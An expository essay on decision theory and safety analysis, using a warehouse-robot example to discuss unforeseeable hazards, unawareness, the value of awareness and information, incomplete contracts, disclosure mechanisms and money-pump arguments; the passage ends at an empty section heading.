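# Foreseeable and Unforeseeable Hazards: How Anticipation Changes Safety Analysis for an Agent

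## Foreseen, foreseeable and unforeseeable hazards

A hazard is a possible state of affairs in which an act leads to serious loss, such as oil on a factory floor or a borrower who goes bankrupt a week after the loan. Safety analysis tries to establish which hazards an act carries, how likely they are, and how to make them less likely or less harmful. It can do this only for hazards that someone has thought of. The agent is the person, organisation or machine that chooses the act. If a hazard is missing from the agent's picture of the world, the agent can avoid it only by luck.

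An agent has foreseen a hazard if it considered the hazard before choosing. A hazard is foreseeable if the agent could have considered it with the knowledge and effort available to it, whether or not it did, or if someone meeting a stated standard, such as "a competent engineer with a day to spare", could have. Otherwise the hazard is unforeseeable. Lawyers have argued over the word "foreseeable" for more than a century. Economists and computer scientists have for some decades studied the failure to consider something relevant. According to Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, philosophers began studying it only recently.

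### A robot, two routes and a spill

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, divides a choice into acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the options open to the agent. States are the ways the world might be that matter to the choice, and a state space is the set of states that a person or model distinguishes. An act and a state together determine an outcome, and its utility is a number that measures how much the agent values it.

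Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a load across a building. The short route is worth 10, and the long route is worth 8 because it takes longer. If there is a spill on the short route, the robot skids into the shelving and the trip is worth −100. These numbers, and the later ones for this robot, are illustrative.

| | No spill on the short route | Spill on the short route |
|---|---|---|
| Take the short route | 10 | −100 |
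| Take the long route | 8 | 8 |

Probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly someone believes a state is the actual one, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of the state that produces it. An observer is someone who assesses the robot from outside with a different picture of the world. This observer has worked in the building and puts the chance of a spill at 5%. For the observer, the short route has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5. The long route has 8, whatever the state of the floor, so the observer would send the robot the long way. The robot has never considered spills, so its table has no second column. It expects 10 from the short route and takes that route.

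Steele and Stefánsson describe two kinds of argument for ranking acts by expected utility. One is that if the same choice were repeated many times, independently each time, the average result would settle close to the expected utility. The other, more prominent in the literature, is that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions (for example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) ranks its options as if it had probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility. Neither argument would alert the robot to the missing column. Its preferences are already consistent, so checking them for consistency would not reveal the omission.

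The robot has a figure for the short route even though the true result depends on something it has not thought about. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, describe a similar case. An investor can buy an umbrella, save the money, or invest it in Haiti, where it will return 10, or −100 if there is a revolution. The investor has thought only about whether it will rain. The investor can still value the umbrella, which pays 5 in the rain and 6 otherwise, whether or not there is a revolution, but cannot value the investment in the same way, because the state "rain" includes both rain with a revolution and rain without one. One proposal they discuss, by Modica, Rustichini and Tallon, is that the investor tacitly assumes a default of no revolution and so takes the return to be 10. The robot treats spills in the same way. Without having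 judged the floor to be dry, it assigns 10 to a single state that covers both dry and wet floors, although that figure is correct only for dry ones.

### Four positions towards one hazard

There are four cases for how well the robot could have anticipated the spill. In the first, it had a probability for the spill. If spills occurred on one in twenty of several thousand logged runs, the robot can make the same calculation as the observer and take the long route.

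The robot might have thought of spills but had no definite probability for them. Suppose the warehouse has just begun to store a new solvent and nobody has any records. The robot can only place the chance of a spill somewhere between 1% and 10%. The short route has an expected utility of 8.9 at 1% and −1 at 10%. The long route's utility of 8 lies between these values, so expected utility doesn't determine which route is better until the robot narrows the range or adopts a further rule.

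The agent calculates 10 for the short route whether it considered a spill and assigned it probability zero or, as in the example, never thought of spills.

The distinction between the first two positions goes back to the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases where we know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases where we cannot form such a group because the situation is too close to unique. His typical business example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory, who cannot rely on statistics because there are too few similar decisions to tabulate. The distinction mattered to Knight because a firm that knows how often a loss occurs can spread it over many ventures and enter it as a fixed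 cost, but cannot do this with a loss of unknown frequency. He thought it did not always matter to the person choosing, because people facing a single isolated case express their opinion as odds anyway and act on it as they would on a measured risk.

Both of Knight's categories assume that the decision-maker has thought of the event. In his urn example, one man knows only that the urn contains red and black balls, while another knows that there are three red balls for each black one. The first has to bet at even odds and the second can do better, but both know which colours may be drawn. Someone who did not know that the urn also held a white ball would have a different kind of problem. Knight gave that kind a single sentence, included for completeness, about occurrences so unexpected by anyone that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

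Later literature treats unawareness as a separate category. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) extends Knight's scheme to three terms. Under risk, the decision-maker conceives of all the relevant contingencies and can assign them probabilities. Under ambiguity, the decision-maker conceives of them all but has difficulty assigning probabilities. Under unawareness, the decision-maker doesn't conceive of some of them, which Schipper describes as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Someone who is unaware of an event has no thought of it at all, which is different from thinking it unlikely or impossible.

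### Telling unawareness from probability zero

That last difference needs an argument, because the robot drives down the short route in either case and nobody could detect the difference by watching it. Dekel and colleagues concede that in some settings the default model (no revolution, no spill) is equivalent to ordinary expected utility with probability zero on the unforeseen states. If the two were equivalent in every setting, a separate notion of unawareness would be unnecessary.

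They separate the two by looking at what happens when the agent hears something uninformative, such as "event x might or might not happen". Let x be a spill on the short route and call the remark T. T is true whatever the floor is like, so its probability is 1. The standard rule for learning, conditionalisation, sets the new probability of x at P(x and T) / P(T), which equals P(x). A robot that began at 5% or at zero therefore stays there. A robot that had never thought of spills has no P(x) to update. The remark adds a column to its table, and the robot has to assign it a probability. If it settles on 5%, it changes its route, although it has learned nothing about the floor.

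*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) uses the same test in a model of someone who must deal with an agent of unknown type. According to the paper, the question "Have you considered that the agent could have type θ?" should not change her mind if she is already certain that the type is not θ, but she may reassess everything if θ had never occurred to her.

The test works in only one direction, because an unchanged choice does not prove that the robot had already considered spills. A robot that first thinks of spills on hearing the remark, and gives them a probability of 1%, will still take the short route, since 8.9 is greater than 8. Real remarks also usually carry information. A safety officer who mentions spills may well have just seen one, so a robot that already gave them a probability of 1% may sensibly raise it to 5%. Unawareness still differs from probability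 zero, because conditionalisation cannot raise a probability from zero on any evidence that the agent thought possible. If an agent seems to have ruled out spills but changes its route when someone merely mentions them, it either had never thought of them or has broken this rule.

Dekel and colleagues also use contracts to argue that failing to foresee a contingency is different from giving it probability zero. People sometimes prefer a short contract to a long one because they can anticipate the relevant contingencies of the next year better than those of the next twenty. If they simply gave the unforeseen contingencies probability zero, they would see no harm in leaving them out of the long contract, and the short one would have no advantage in this respect. Their caution only makes sense if they suspect that they have missed something. An agent can have this suspicion, called awareness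 of unawareness, without being able to say what is missing, and a formal theory of unawareness has to account for both the suspicion and the inability.

### Within whose reach?

People can fail to foresee a hazard that they are able to conceive of. Dekel and colleagues think that parties writing a contract could typically include the contingencies they overlook if they took enough time. Steele and Stefánsson also allow for such oversights in their definition of awareness. They count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. She may be unaware of it because she lacks the concepts or because she is absent-minded, and they doubt that there is a sharp line between the two. They are probably right to treat the two alike when describing a decision, since the possibility plays no part in it either way.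 The difference matters more for safety, because a checklist may help with absent-mindedness, but nobody can list a hazard they have no concept of.

One of their examples is close to the absent-minded end. A conservationist in Australia is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers two states, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not. It does not occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself, though she thinks about pests all day and needs no new concept to see the possibility. In the historical episode behind the example, in the 1920s, the moth destroyed the cactus and did not become a pest, though other predators imported into Australia turned out worse.

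Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904 when some people saw imported coal as a viable alternative, is further along the scale. Scientists had found in the previous century that human activity could warm the climate through the greenhouse effect, but this became widely known only in the 1970s. Steele and Stefánsson think it safe to assume that the officials who chose hydropower were unaware of it. In their account, the officials arguably made the right choice but missed one of the best reasons for it. In 1904 the climatic hazard of coal was foreseeable for a few specialists and for any minister who consulted one. By 1990 it was foreseeable for anyone who read a newspaper. A statement that a hazard was foreseeable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom, when, and with how much effort. The observer can foresee the spill, but whether the robot can depends on how it is built.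 If it can query the building's incident log and has some category for slippery floors, a few seconds' search before setting off would be enough. If its map contains only walls and shelves, no amount of searching the map will reveal a spill.

Even for a given agent at a given moment, people use "foreseeable" in a stronger and a weaker sense. Burri (2020), in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, compares two cases. In one, a conscientious driver loses control of a well-kept car and threatens to kill a pedestrian. In the other, a homeowner flips the switch in his hall, as he does every evening, and through an extraordinary chain of coincidences this will cause a flash of lightning in a nearby house that kills his neighbour. Most people feel that the driver could foresee the harm in some way that the homeowner could not. Yet if "foreseeable" means that the harm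 would come as no surprise, neither harm was foreseeable, and if it means that one could have conceived of it, both were. Burri distinguishes the cases by asking whether the activity comes with duties of care, as driving does and switching on a light does not. This test helps less with an activity so new that nobody has yet worked out what care it requires. A standard of knowledge and effort also distinguishes the cases, because anyone who learns to drive hears that cars fail, whereas a homeowner could not discover the coincidence in the wiring through any reasonable inquiry.

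Finally, foreseeability depends on how the event is described, which is the easiest factor to overlook. "Some accident on this route" may be foreseeable when "a solvent spill at the third bay" is not, even though both could describe the same skid. The general event happens whenever the specific one does, so it is at least as probable, and it takes less knowledge to think of. Clarence Morris, an American scholar of accident law quoted in *Foreseeability Conventions*, complained that courts could reach either verdict in most cases by choosing how much detail to put into the facts. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects AI developers to argue that a harm was unforeseeable because its specific causal pathway was novel.

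Which description matters depends on the decision. Dekel and colleagues describe a commuter choosing a route to work who never thinks of most of the things that could delay her, such as roadworks or a passing ambulance. As long as she has a good estimate of how long each route takes, it makes no difference which delays she has foreseen. The robot could be in the same position. If spills occur on one run in twenty, a long enough record of past trips would show the short route averaging about 4.5, and a robot with that record would take the long route without any notion of a spill. But it still could not steer round the third bay or ask someone to store the solvent elsewhere.

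## What an agent can do once it foresees a hazard

Once the robot's table includes spills at a probability of 5%, the robot can either switch to the long route or inspect the floor before setting off. Suppose an inspection always detects any spill, and the lost time reduces utility by 1. The robot then takes the short route if the floor is dry, for a utility of 9, and the long route if there is a spill, for a utility of 7. Inspecting therefore has an expected utility of 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 7 = 8.9, compared with 8 for the long route and 4.5 for the short route.

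The best choice depends on the probability of a spill, p. The short route is worth 10 − 110p, because a spill turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 100. Inspecting is worth 9(1 − p) + 7p, or 9 − 2p, and the long route is worth 8 whatever p is. The short route and inspecting are equally good when 10 − 110p = 9 − 2p, which gives p = 1/108, or about 0.9%. Inspecting and the long route are equally good when 9 − 2p = 8, which gives p = 50%.

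| Probability of a spill | Best choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.9% | Short route without looking | 10 − 110p |
| From about 0.9% to 50% | Inspect, then choose a route | 9 − 2p |
| Above 50% | Long route without looking | 8 |

The robot rarely needs an exact figure because the middle band is so wide. For the new solvent, inspecting is better than either route anywhere from 1% to 10%.

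Real inspections miss some spills. If this one misses a fraction m of them, the robot runs into those on the short route and gets −101 instead of 7. At a 5% chance of a spill, inspecting is then worth 8.9 − 5.4m, which falls below 8 once the inspection misses more than one spill in six.

The robot can also ask someone to remove the hazard. If moving the solvent prevents all spills on the short route, every trip is worth 10, so the move is worthwhile as long as it reduces utility by less than 1.1 per trip. Insurance helps less. If we treat the utilities as money, a policy that paid 110 after a spill would have a fair premium of 5.5 per trip, and the short route would bring in 4.5 with certainty. The owner would no longer risk losing 100, but would still do better with the long route.

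### What awareness adds and what information adds

The observer can split the robot's total improvement of 4.4 into a part from awareness and a part from information. Without spills in its table, the robot takes the short route, which is really worth 4.5. Once it foresees spills, it can take the long route, which is worth 8, so awareness adds 3.5. Inspecting raises the value to 8.9, so information adds another 0.9.

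The robot could not have made this calculation before it thought of spills. It expected 10 then, so by its own reckoning foresight made its prospects worse. It can calculate the value of an inspection before carrying one out, but to calculate the value of becoming aware of a hazard, it would already need that hazard's column, which is missing from its table.

Awareness can also leave an agent worse off if it misjudges the hazard's probability. If spills happened on one trip in a thousand, the short route would be worth 9.89, and a robot unaware of spills would do well to take it. A robot that learned about spills but estimated their probability at 5% would inspect every time and average about 9, nearly 0.9 less per trip than the unaware robot.

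Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, asked how the two values are related. He defines the value of information in the usual way, as the gain in expected return from choosing after learning the state instead of before. The value of awareness is the gain from taking all the states into account when choosing. In his main example there are two equally likely states, and each option is a pair of payoffs, one for each state. The agent can get at most 2 in either state, and getting 2 in one means getting 0 in the other. An agent aware of only the first state chooses (2, 0) and averages 1. An agent that always knows the state in advance gets 2, so awareness and information together add 1.

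How this total divides between awareness and information depends on the agent's options. Suppose the two states are flood and drought, and the agent splits a fixed budget between flood defences and water tanks, so that its payoffs in the two states always add to 2. Every split gives an average payoff of 1, so awareness alone adds nothing and information adds 1. If the agent could instead build a reservoir that protected it almost fully in both states, awareness would add nearly 1 and information almost nothing. Quiggin shows more generally that, for a class of sets of options, the value of information falls as the value of awareness rises.

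The same thing happens to the robot. If inspections didn't reduce utility, a robot that always knew the state of the floor would average 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9, which is 5.4 more than the unaware robot. Awareness accounts for 3.5 of this difference and information for 1.9. Now suppose the robot can also crawl along the short route, which is worth 9 on a dry floor and 6 on a wet one. Crawling has an expected utility of 8.85, so awareness now accounts for 4.35 and information for 1.05. The total is still 5.4, but an inspection that reduced utility by 1 would now leave the robot only 0.05 better off than crawling.

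The total is constant partly because of how Quiggin sets up the comparison. He compares only sets of options that offer the same best payoff in each state, which fixes what a fully informed agent gets, and he assumes that an unaware agent gets nothing in the state it has not considered. An aware but uninformed agent gets something between these two levels, so a choice that raises the gain from awareness lowers the gain from information by the same amount. He also treats information as free and complete. The robot example does not fit these assumptions, because the robot loses 100 in the state it overlooks and 1 when it inspects. His result is still useful for deciding where to direct effort. If a precaution takes few resources and works in every state, most of the benefit comes from thinking of the hazard at all. If precautions compete for the same resources, the agent also needs to find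 out which state it is in.

### When information makes things worse

An agent that understands a free piece of information can't expect to do worse by having it, since it can always choose as it would have without it. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that an agent with limited awareness can do worse. The agent in the model has a correct prior about the events it is aware of and understands its actions and payoffs. But its awareness varies, and what has or has not come to its mind is evidence about the world. The agent misunderstands this evidence, and may choose worse than it would have with no information.

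The robot's payoffs illustrate how this might happen. Suppose there are two bays on the short route. There is a spill at bay A with probability 1.5%, at bay B with probability 1.5%, and at neither with probability 97%. The robot cannot inspect the bays. The short route has an expected payoff of 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × (−100) = 6.7, so the robot takes the long route and gets 8. The warehouse then installs a free scanner. It sends the message "bay A is dry" or "bay B is dry" for each dry bay, and sends nothing about a wet one. The robot is aware of both possible spills, but it never thinks of a message about a particular bay until it receives one.

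When both bays are dry, the robot receives both messages and rightly takes the short route. When there is a spill at bay A, it receives only the message about bay B. A robot that knew how the scanner worked would infer from the missing message that bay A was wet, but this robot doesn't realise that a message is missing. It only rules out a spill at bay B. That leaves a spill at bay A, initially 1.5% likely, and no spill, initially 97% likely, so the robot puts the chance of a spill at just over 1.5%. The short route now seems to be worth about 8.3, so the robot takes it and skids. The same happens when the spill is at bay B. The robot therefore takes the short route on every trip and averages 6.7, which is 1.3 less than it would average without the free scanner. If it understood the missing messages, it would average 9.94.

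Every message in the example is true, and the robot's probabilities for spills are correct. The robot's mistake is to count a message's arrival as evidence but not its absence. A robot with a memory would probably correct this after a few trips, once it had seen both messages and could notice when one was missing. The warehouse could prevent the mistake from the start by giving the robot a list of the bays the scanner covers.

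### Managing without the cause

An agent can sometimes avoid a hazard without identifying it. The commuter needed only travel times, and the robot needed only a long log of past trips. Quiggin considers a related case, in which an agent does not distinguish between two states and considers only options that give the same result in both. In his symmetrical example, this agent makes the same choice as one that is fully aware but uninformed, so awareness alone does not change the choice. Similarly, a robot that used only routes with unvarying results would take the long route from the start.

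With the log, the robot would get 3.5 of the available 4.4. The other 0.9 comes from inspecting, and the robot can't inspect for something it can't describe. The log also has to be long enough to include spills. If spills happen on one trip in twenty, a log of twenty trips has a 36% chance of containing none, and the short route would then appear to be worth a steady 10. Conditions must also have stayed the same, because an average from before the solvent arrived is no guide to trips made afterwards.

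Economists have had a similar argument about contracts. A contract is incomplete if it leaves open what should happen in some contingency that matters to the parties. Dekel and colleagues summarise an influential explanation by Grossman, Hart and Moore, in which both parties can observe certain facts but cannot prove them to a court. The contract therefore can't depend on those facts, and can only settle who will have the right to decide later. Maskin and Tirole (1999) replied in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that the cost of describing future states, or even of foreseeing them, need not prevent the parties from reaching the best possible contract, as long as they can forecast their possible payoffs and the probability of each.

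A simplified contract shows how this could work. A buyer orders a machine for next year. Neither party can describe the machine yet, but both expect it to be worth either 100 or 60 to the buyer. They agree on a price of 70 if it is worth 100 and 50 if it is worth 60. Both will later know the value but a court will not, so the buyer is tempted to claim 60 even if the machine is worth 100. The contract therefore lets the seller challenge the claim. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 40 and may then buy the machine for 80. A buyer who values it at 100 will accept, because the purchase gains them 20, and the seller keeps the fine. A buyer who values it at 60 will refuse, and the seller then has to pay a fine of 40 to a third party as well. The seller therefore has a reason to challenge only false claims. A buyer who lies about a machine worth 100 ends up with −20 and an honest one with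 30, so the contract discourages lying without requiring anyone to describe the machine in advance.

The scheme works only if both parties keep to the penalties. After a wrongful challenge, both have paid fines and no sale has taken place, so they would gain by cancelling the fines and trading after all. If they expect to do that, the fines no longer deter them. Maskin and Tirole's result is therefore most general when the parties can commit not to renegotiate. If they can renegotiate, the result still holds provided they are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

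Critics have mostly questioned how much the parties have to understand. Dekel and colleagues report a suggestion by Maskin and Tirole themselves that people of limited rationality may not understand such complex schemes well enough to use them. Dekel and colleagues also doubt that people who fail to foresee contingencies will correctly anticipate how much those contingencies will matter to them, though they expect that dropping this assumption would change little of interest. A supplement to a textbook from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku observes that nobody sees such mechanisms in the real economy. It describes Hart's alternative explanation, in which a seller who feels cheated by the price a contract produces may deliver poorer goods, so the parties do better with a simple fixed price.

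The dispute is mainly about why contracts are incomplete, and less about what follows when they are. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) responded to Maskin and Tirole with a model intended to give incompleteness a rigorous foundation. Tirole (1999) discussed a tension in the literature between assuming that people are rational and assuming that transaction costs limit their contracts. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, called the literature's conclusions about ownership valuable and criticized only its theoretical foundations.

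For safety, the most important condition is that the parties can forecast their payoffs. Two firms that expect a 5% chance of an accident costing them 100 can agree on how to share the loss without listing the possible causes. The unaware robot fails this condition because it expects 10 from every trip. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) also distinguishes Maskin and Tirole's parties, who are aware of every payoff consequence but cannot describe it in advance, from unaware parties, who may overlook some of the consequences.

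Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this literature to the objectives that designers give to AI systems. They compared a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour, to a contract, and argued that designers will inevitably leave things out of it. In one of their examples, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes, and a vase that its designer did not foresee stands in its path. A human worker hired to carry boxes would walk round the vase even if the contract didn't mention it, because law and custom supply terms that the parties have left out, whereas the robot has only its reward function. They therefore proposed research on AI systems that can fill gaps in their objectives from similar sources. Unlike Maskin and Tirole's approach, this one doesn't require the designer to forecast the payoffs, but it works only for hazards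 about which people already have settled expectations, which they may not have for a new solvent.

### When it pays to warn someone

An agent can also learn of a hazard from somebody else, if that person has a reason to mention it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* studies this in procurement. A buyer wants to hire a contractor but doesn't know his costs, and she hasn't even thought of some of the possible ones. Before she offers terms, he can tell her that those costs are possible.

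In a simplified case with a single job, the buyer thinks that the contractor's cost is either 40 or 60, and offers 60 to be sure of a deal. A contractor whose cost is 80 would refuse, so he gains by telling her that a cost of 80 is possible. If she then offers 80, contractors with costs of 40 and 60 earn 20 more than before, so they would also want to tell her. But if the cost she has overlooked is 20, a contractor with that cost makes a profit of 40 at her price of 60 and doesn't want to tell her about it. The other contractors don't want to tell her either, because they would look expensive by comparison.

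The same pattern holds in the full model, in which the buyer also chooses how much to order. Every contractor whose cost is higher than any she has considered wants to warn her, because otherwise she won't offer him a contract he can accept. If there are three possible costs and she has overlooked the highest, the contractors with lower costs also want to warn her. If there are more than three, some of them may prefer to keep quiet, because after the warning she may concentrate on the higher costs and stop designing contracts for them, leaving them to take terms meant for someone else. If she is unaware only of lower costs, no contractor tells her.

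A contractor who would have to pay for a hazard has a reason to mention it before the parties agree on a price, while someone who profits from the other side's ignorance has a reason to keep quiet. The paper cites Filiz-Ozbay (2012), in which an insurer is aware of contingencies that the customer has not considered and has an incentive to mention only some of them in the contract.

People can protect themselves against a seller's silence if they know what the seller might be withholding. A car buyer who asks about flood damage and gets no answer will suspect the worst, so the owner of an undamaged car has good reason to answer. When buyers reason this way, nearly all sellers disclose what they know. A buyer who has never thought of flood damage won't ask about it or draw any conclusion from the seller's silence. The paper credits Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) with showing that the pressure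 to disclose fails when buyers are unaware in this way. The robot with the scanner failed for the same reason, though nobody was trying to mislead it.

One remedy is to pay those who foresee a hazard to disclose it. Pram and Schipper describe a building site near a railway station where digging may turn up an unexploded Second World War bomb, which would delay the work. A buyer who has never thought of bombs can't ask the bidders about them, and a bidder who has thought of them may prefer not to mention them. Once the buyer knows, she can ask every bidder to price the delay. Pram and Schipper propose an auction with several rounds in which the bidders pool the cost factors they have thought of.

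A shorter version of the work, *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025), includes an example with three cost items, a, b and c. One bidder has thought of a and b, and prices them at 23 and 41, for a total of 64. A rival has thought of b and c, and prices them at 38 and 29, for a total of 67. A mediator sends the combined list to both bidders, and each must price the item it missed without changing its earlier figures. Suppose the first bidder prices c at 16, which raises its total to 80. The rival, which began with the higher bid, now has the lower one if it prices a below 13. The rounds continue until neither bidder has anything to add.

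In the procurement version, the buyer gives the job to the lowest bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid. If a single bidder was the first to report everything on the final pooled list, the buyer also pays that bidder a reward, whether or not it wins the job. In the example, a bidder would collect the reward if it had listed all three items at the outset and its rival had not. The size of the reward reflects how much the new awareness could affect the total benefit to everyone involved. Pram and Schipper prove that, under their assumptions, each bidder does best by reporting honestly and completely whatever the others do, as far as it can anticipate at each stage.

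Those assumptions are fairly strong. Bidders may overlook a cost but do not misjudge the costs they are aware of. They can hide an item they have thought of but can't claim to have thought of one they haven't. In practice, a buyer who paid for warnings would also have to guard against bidders who padded their lists with far-fetched hazards.

In the general version of the mechanism, which covers collective decisions as well as procurement, participants may have to help fund a reward for whoever first raised the others' awareness. Someone may join willingly, then learn of a hazard that had never occurred to them and owe part of the reward for the warning. Pram and Schipper point out that this may make people who suspect gaps in their own awareness reluctant to take part. In the procurement version, the buyer pays the reward, so bidders do not face this risk.

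## How foresight protects an agent across a series of choices

An agent can end up worse off after a series of choices even if each choice looks like an improvement when the agent makes it. The standard example is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a small fee, then B in exchange for C and another fee, and finally A in exchange for B and a third fee. If the agent likes each new item enough to pay the fee, it accepts all three offers. It then has A again but has paid three fees.

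In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a dean who exploits a new professor in this way in 1955. Contract A is for a full professorship at $5,000, contract C is for an assistant professorship at $6,000, and contract B falls between them in both rank and pay. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the professor has contract A and has lost $60. She might have such preferences if she puts rank before a small difference in pay but a large difference in pay before rank.

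Sensible-looking rules can also produce cyclic preferences. One such rule, which Rabinowicz discusses in *Money Pump with Foresight*, is to prefer whichever option does better on more criteria. Suppose a designer programs a robot to compare routes this way, and the routes rank as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Energy use | C | A | B |

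A beats B on speed and energy use, B beats C on speed and safety, and C beats A on safety and energy use. The robot's preferences therefore form the same cycle as the professor's, although the ranking on each criterion has no cycle.

### Working backwards through the offers

A myopic agent considers only the offer in front of it, so the dean can take the full $60. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account. It uses backward induction, working out the last choice first and then moving back towards the present.

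Suppose the professor knows that the dean has three offers to make and will stop as soon as she refuses one. If she reached the third offer, she would hold contract B and have paid $40. She prefers A to B, so she would pay another $20 and finish with A, having paid $60. At the second offer, she would hold contract C and have paid $20. She knows that accepting would lead to A at a total price of $60, and she prefers C at $20, so she would refuse. Her choice at the first offer is therefore between keeping A and finishing with C for $20. She prefers C, so she accepts this offer and refuses the next.

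This result depends on which offers she foresees. If she knew only about the first two, she would expect to accept the second and end up with B, having paid $40. She prefers her original contract A to that, so she would refuse the first offer. She would lose nothing, but would miss the swap to C.

Rabinowicz shows that a sophisticated agent escapes any pump of this type, however many items and rounds it has. Such an agent accepts the first offer only if it prefers the final outcome, which it correctly predicts, to what it has now. He also explains why a fair test of someone's preferences should assume such foresight. Anyone can lose to an opponent who knows more, so the professor's loss to a dean with a secret plan would not show a flaw in her preferences.

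### When a refusal does not end the offers

For a while, many philosophers took this as an answer to the money pump. Rabinowicz then found a version in which foresight does not help. Suppose the dean meets the professor exactly three times. If she refuses an offer, the dean repeats it at the next meeting. The outcome depends only on how many swaps she makes.

| Swaps | Final contract | Total paid |
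|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | $0 |
| 1 | C | $20 |
| 2 | B | $40 |
| 3 | A | $60 |

The professor prefers one swap to none, two to one and three to two, but she prefers none to three. At the last meeting she will accept whatever the dean offers, because she prefers it to the contract she holds and no more offers will follow. At the second meeting she knows this, so she expects accepting to lead to one more swap in total than refusing. She prefers that whether she has made one swap so far or none, so she will accept. At the first meeting she therefore expects to accept both later offers. Accepting now leads to three swaps and refusing leads to two, so she accepts and loses $60.

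She foresees this loss from the start. She would rather make no swaps than three, but that would require her to refuse at every meeting, and she predicts that she would not. Rabinowicz proves that the same happens with any number of items and meetings, as long as the fees never outweigh her preference for the next item.

One objection to backward induction is that the professor would depart from it by refusing at the first meeting. It isn't obvious why she should then trust herself to follow it at the second. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) answered this in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* with a pump in which every move that backward induction recommends ends the series.

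In one series of offers with this property, the professor holds contract A, and the dean first offers to close the matter for $20, leaving her with A. If she declines, he offers to swap A for B for free. If she declines that too, he offers to swap A for C for free. Accepting any offer ends the series. She would take C at the last offer because she prefers it to A. She would take B at the second offer because she prefers it to C, which she would end up with if she declined. She prefers A to B even after paying $20, so she pays the dean at the start. Yet she could have kept A without paying by declining all three offers.

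Here the professor doesn't need to trust herself after a mistake. Suppose declining the first offer were rational. She would then reach the second offer with no reason to doubt herself. By the same reasoning, she would see that declining the second offer leads to C, and would take B. But she would have done better to pay the $20, so declining the first offer was not rational.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026) avoid the same assumption in an argument about ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones. They argue that, under general conditions, ambiguity-averse agents will give up something they could have kept without sacrificing anything, and will gain nothing in return. The warehouse robot might be ambiguity-averse if it treated the 1% to 10% range in its estimated probability of a spill as a reason in itself to avoid the short route.

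### Keeping to a plan

The professor could escape all these pumps if she could decide at the start to refuse and stick to that. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute agent considers every outcome it could reach, chooses a plan that leads to one of the best, and follows it even when a later offer would otherwise tempt it. With the persistent dean, the professor could plan to swap once, for C, and refuse after that.

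This assumes that she can pick a best outcome from the whole list, which her preferences between pairs don't settle. It also requires her to turn down B at the second meeting, even though she prefers B to C in a straight choice between the two. McClennen thought that adopting a plan could change an agent's later preferences, so that by the second meeting she would want to keep C. Rabinowicz accepts that some people can do this and that the ability is useful, but he doesn't think rationality requires it. In his view, whether a choice is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when making it. He suggests that an agent should consider only the plans it expects to carry out if it adopts them. The professor could then plan to stop at C only if she knew that she kept her resolutions.

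Rabinowicz also doubts that a preference is irrational just because someone can exploit it. He compares the professor to an agent who expects its own judgement to deteriorate. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that it will soon become unduly sceptical about some hypothesis and give it a probability of 1/2. Its present judgement is that the hypothesis would still have a probability of 3/4 in that case. A bookmaker sells the agent two bets. The first costs 1 and pays 5 if the scepticism sets in. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if the hypothesis is true, with a refund if the scepticism does not set in. Both prices are fair by the agent's present probabilities.

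If the scepticism does not set in, the agent loses 1 on the first bet and gets its 15 back. If it does set in, the agent gains 4 on the first bet but loses 5 on the second by selling it back for 10, which now seems a fair price. Either way, it loses 1 overall. Refusing the early bets would not help if the bookmaker will offer the later deal regardless, since the sceptical agent will still accept it. With a small bonus on each bet, an agent that reasons backwards therefore accepts them all, knowing that it will lose. Rabinowicz does not conclude that the agent was wrong to expect its judgement to deteriorate.

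Rabinowicz admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the professor expects her preferences to stay the same. He adds a case of a married couple who share their property. The wife ranks y first, x second and z third, while her husband would rather have z than y. A trader can sell y to the wife for x, z to the husband for y, and x to the wife for z, collecting a fee each time. Neither spouse has cyclical preferences, but the couple pays three fees to end up with x again. Rabinowicz thinks that a single person's choices at different times may be as poorly coordinated as the couple's, even if none of those choices is irrational.

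Gustafsson takes the opposite view, arguing in his book that money pumps can support each axiom of expected utility theory and rejecting resolute choice as a way out. The disagreement is largely about whether the professor may stick to an earlier plan and refuse B even though she now prefers it. A designer concerned with safety may not need to settle this, because if people can pump a system in practice, its owner loses money whether or not the system's preferences were irrational.

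### Options that an agent cannot rank

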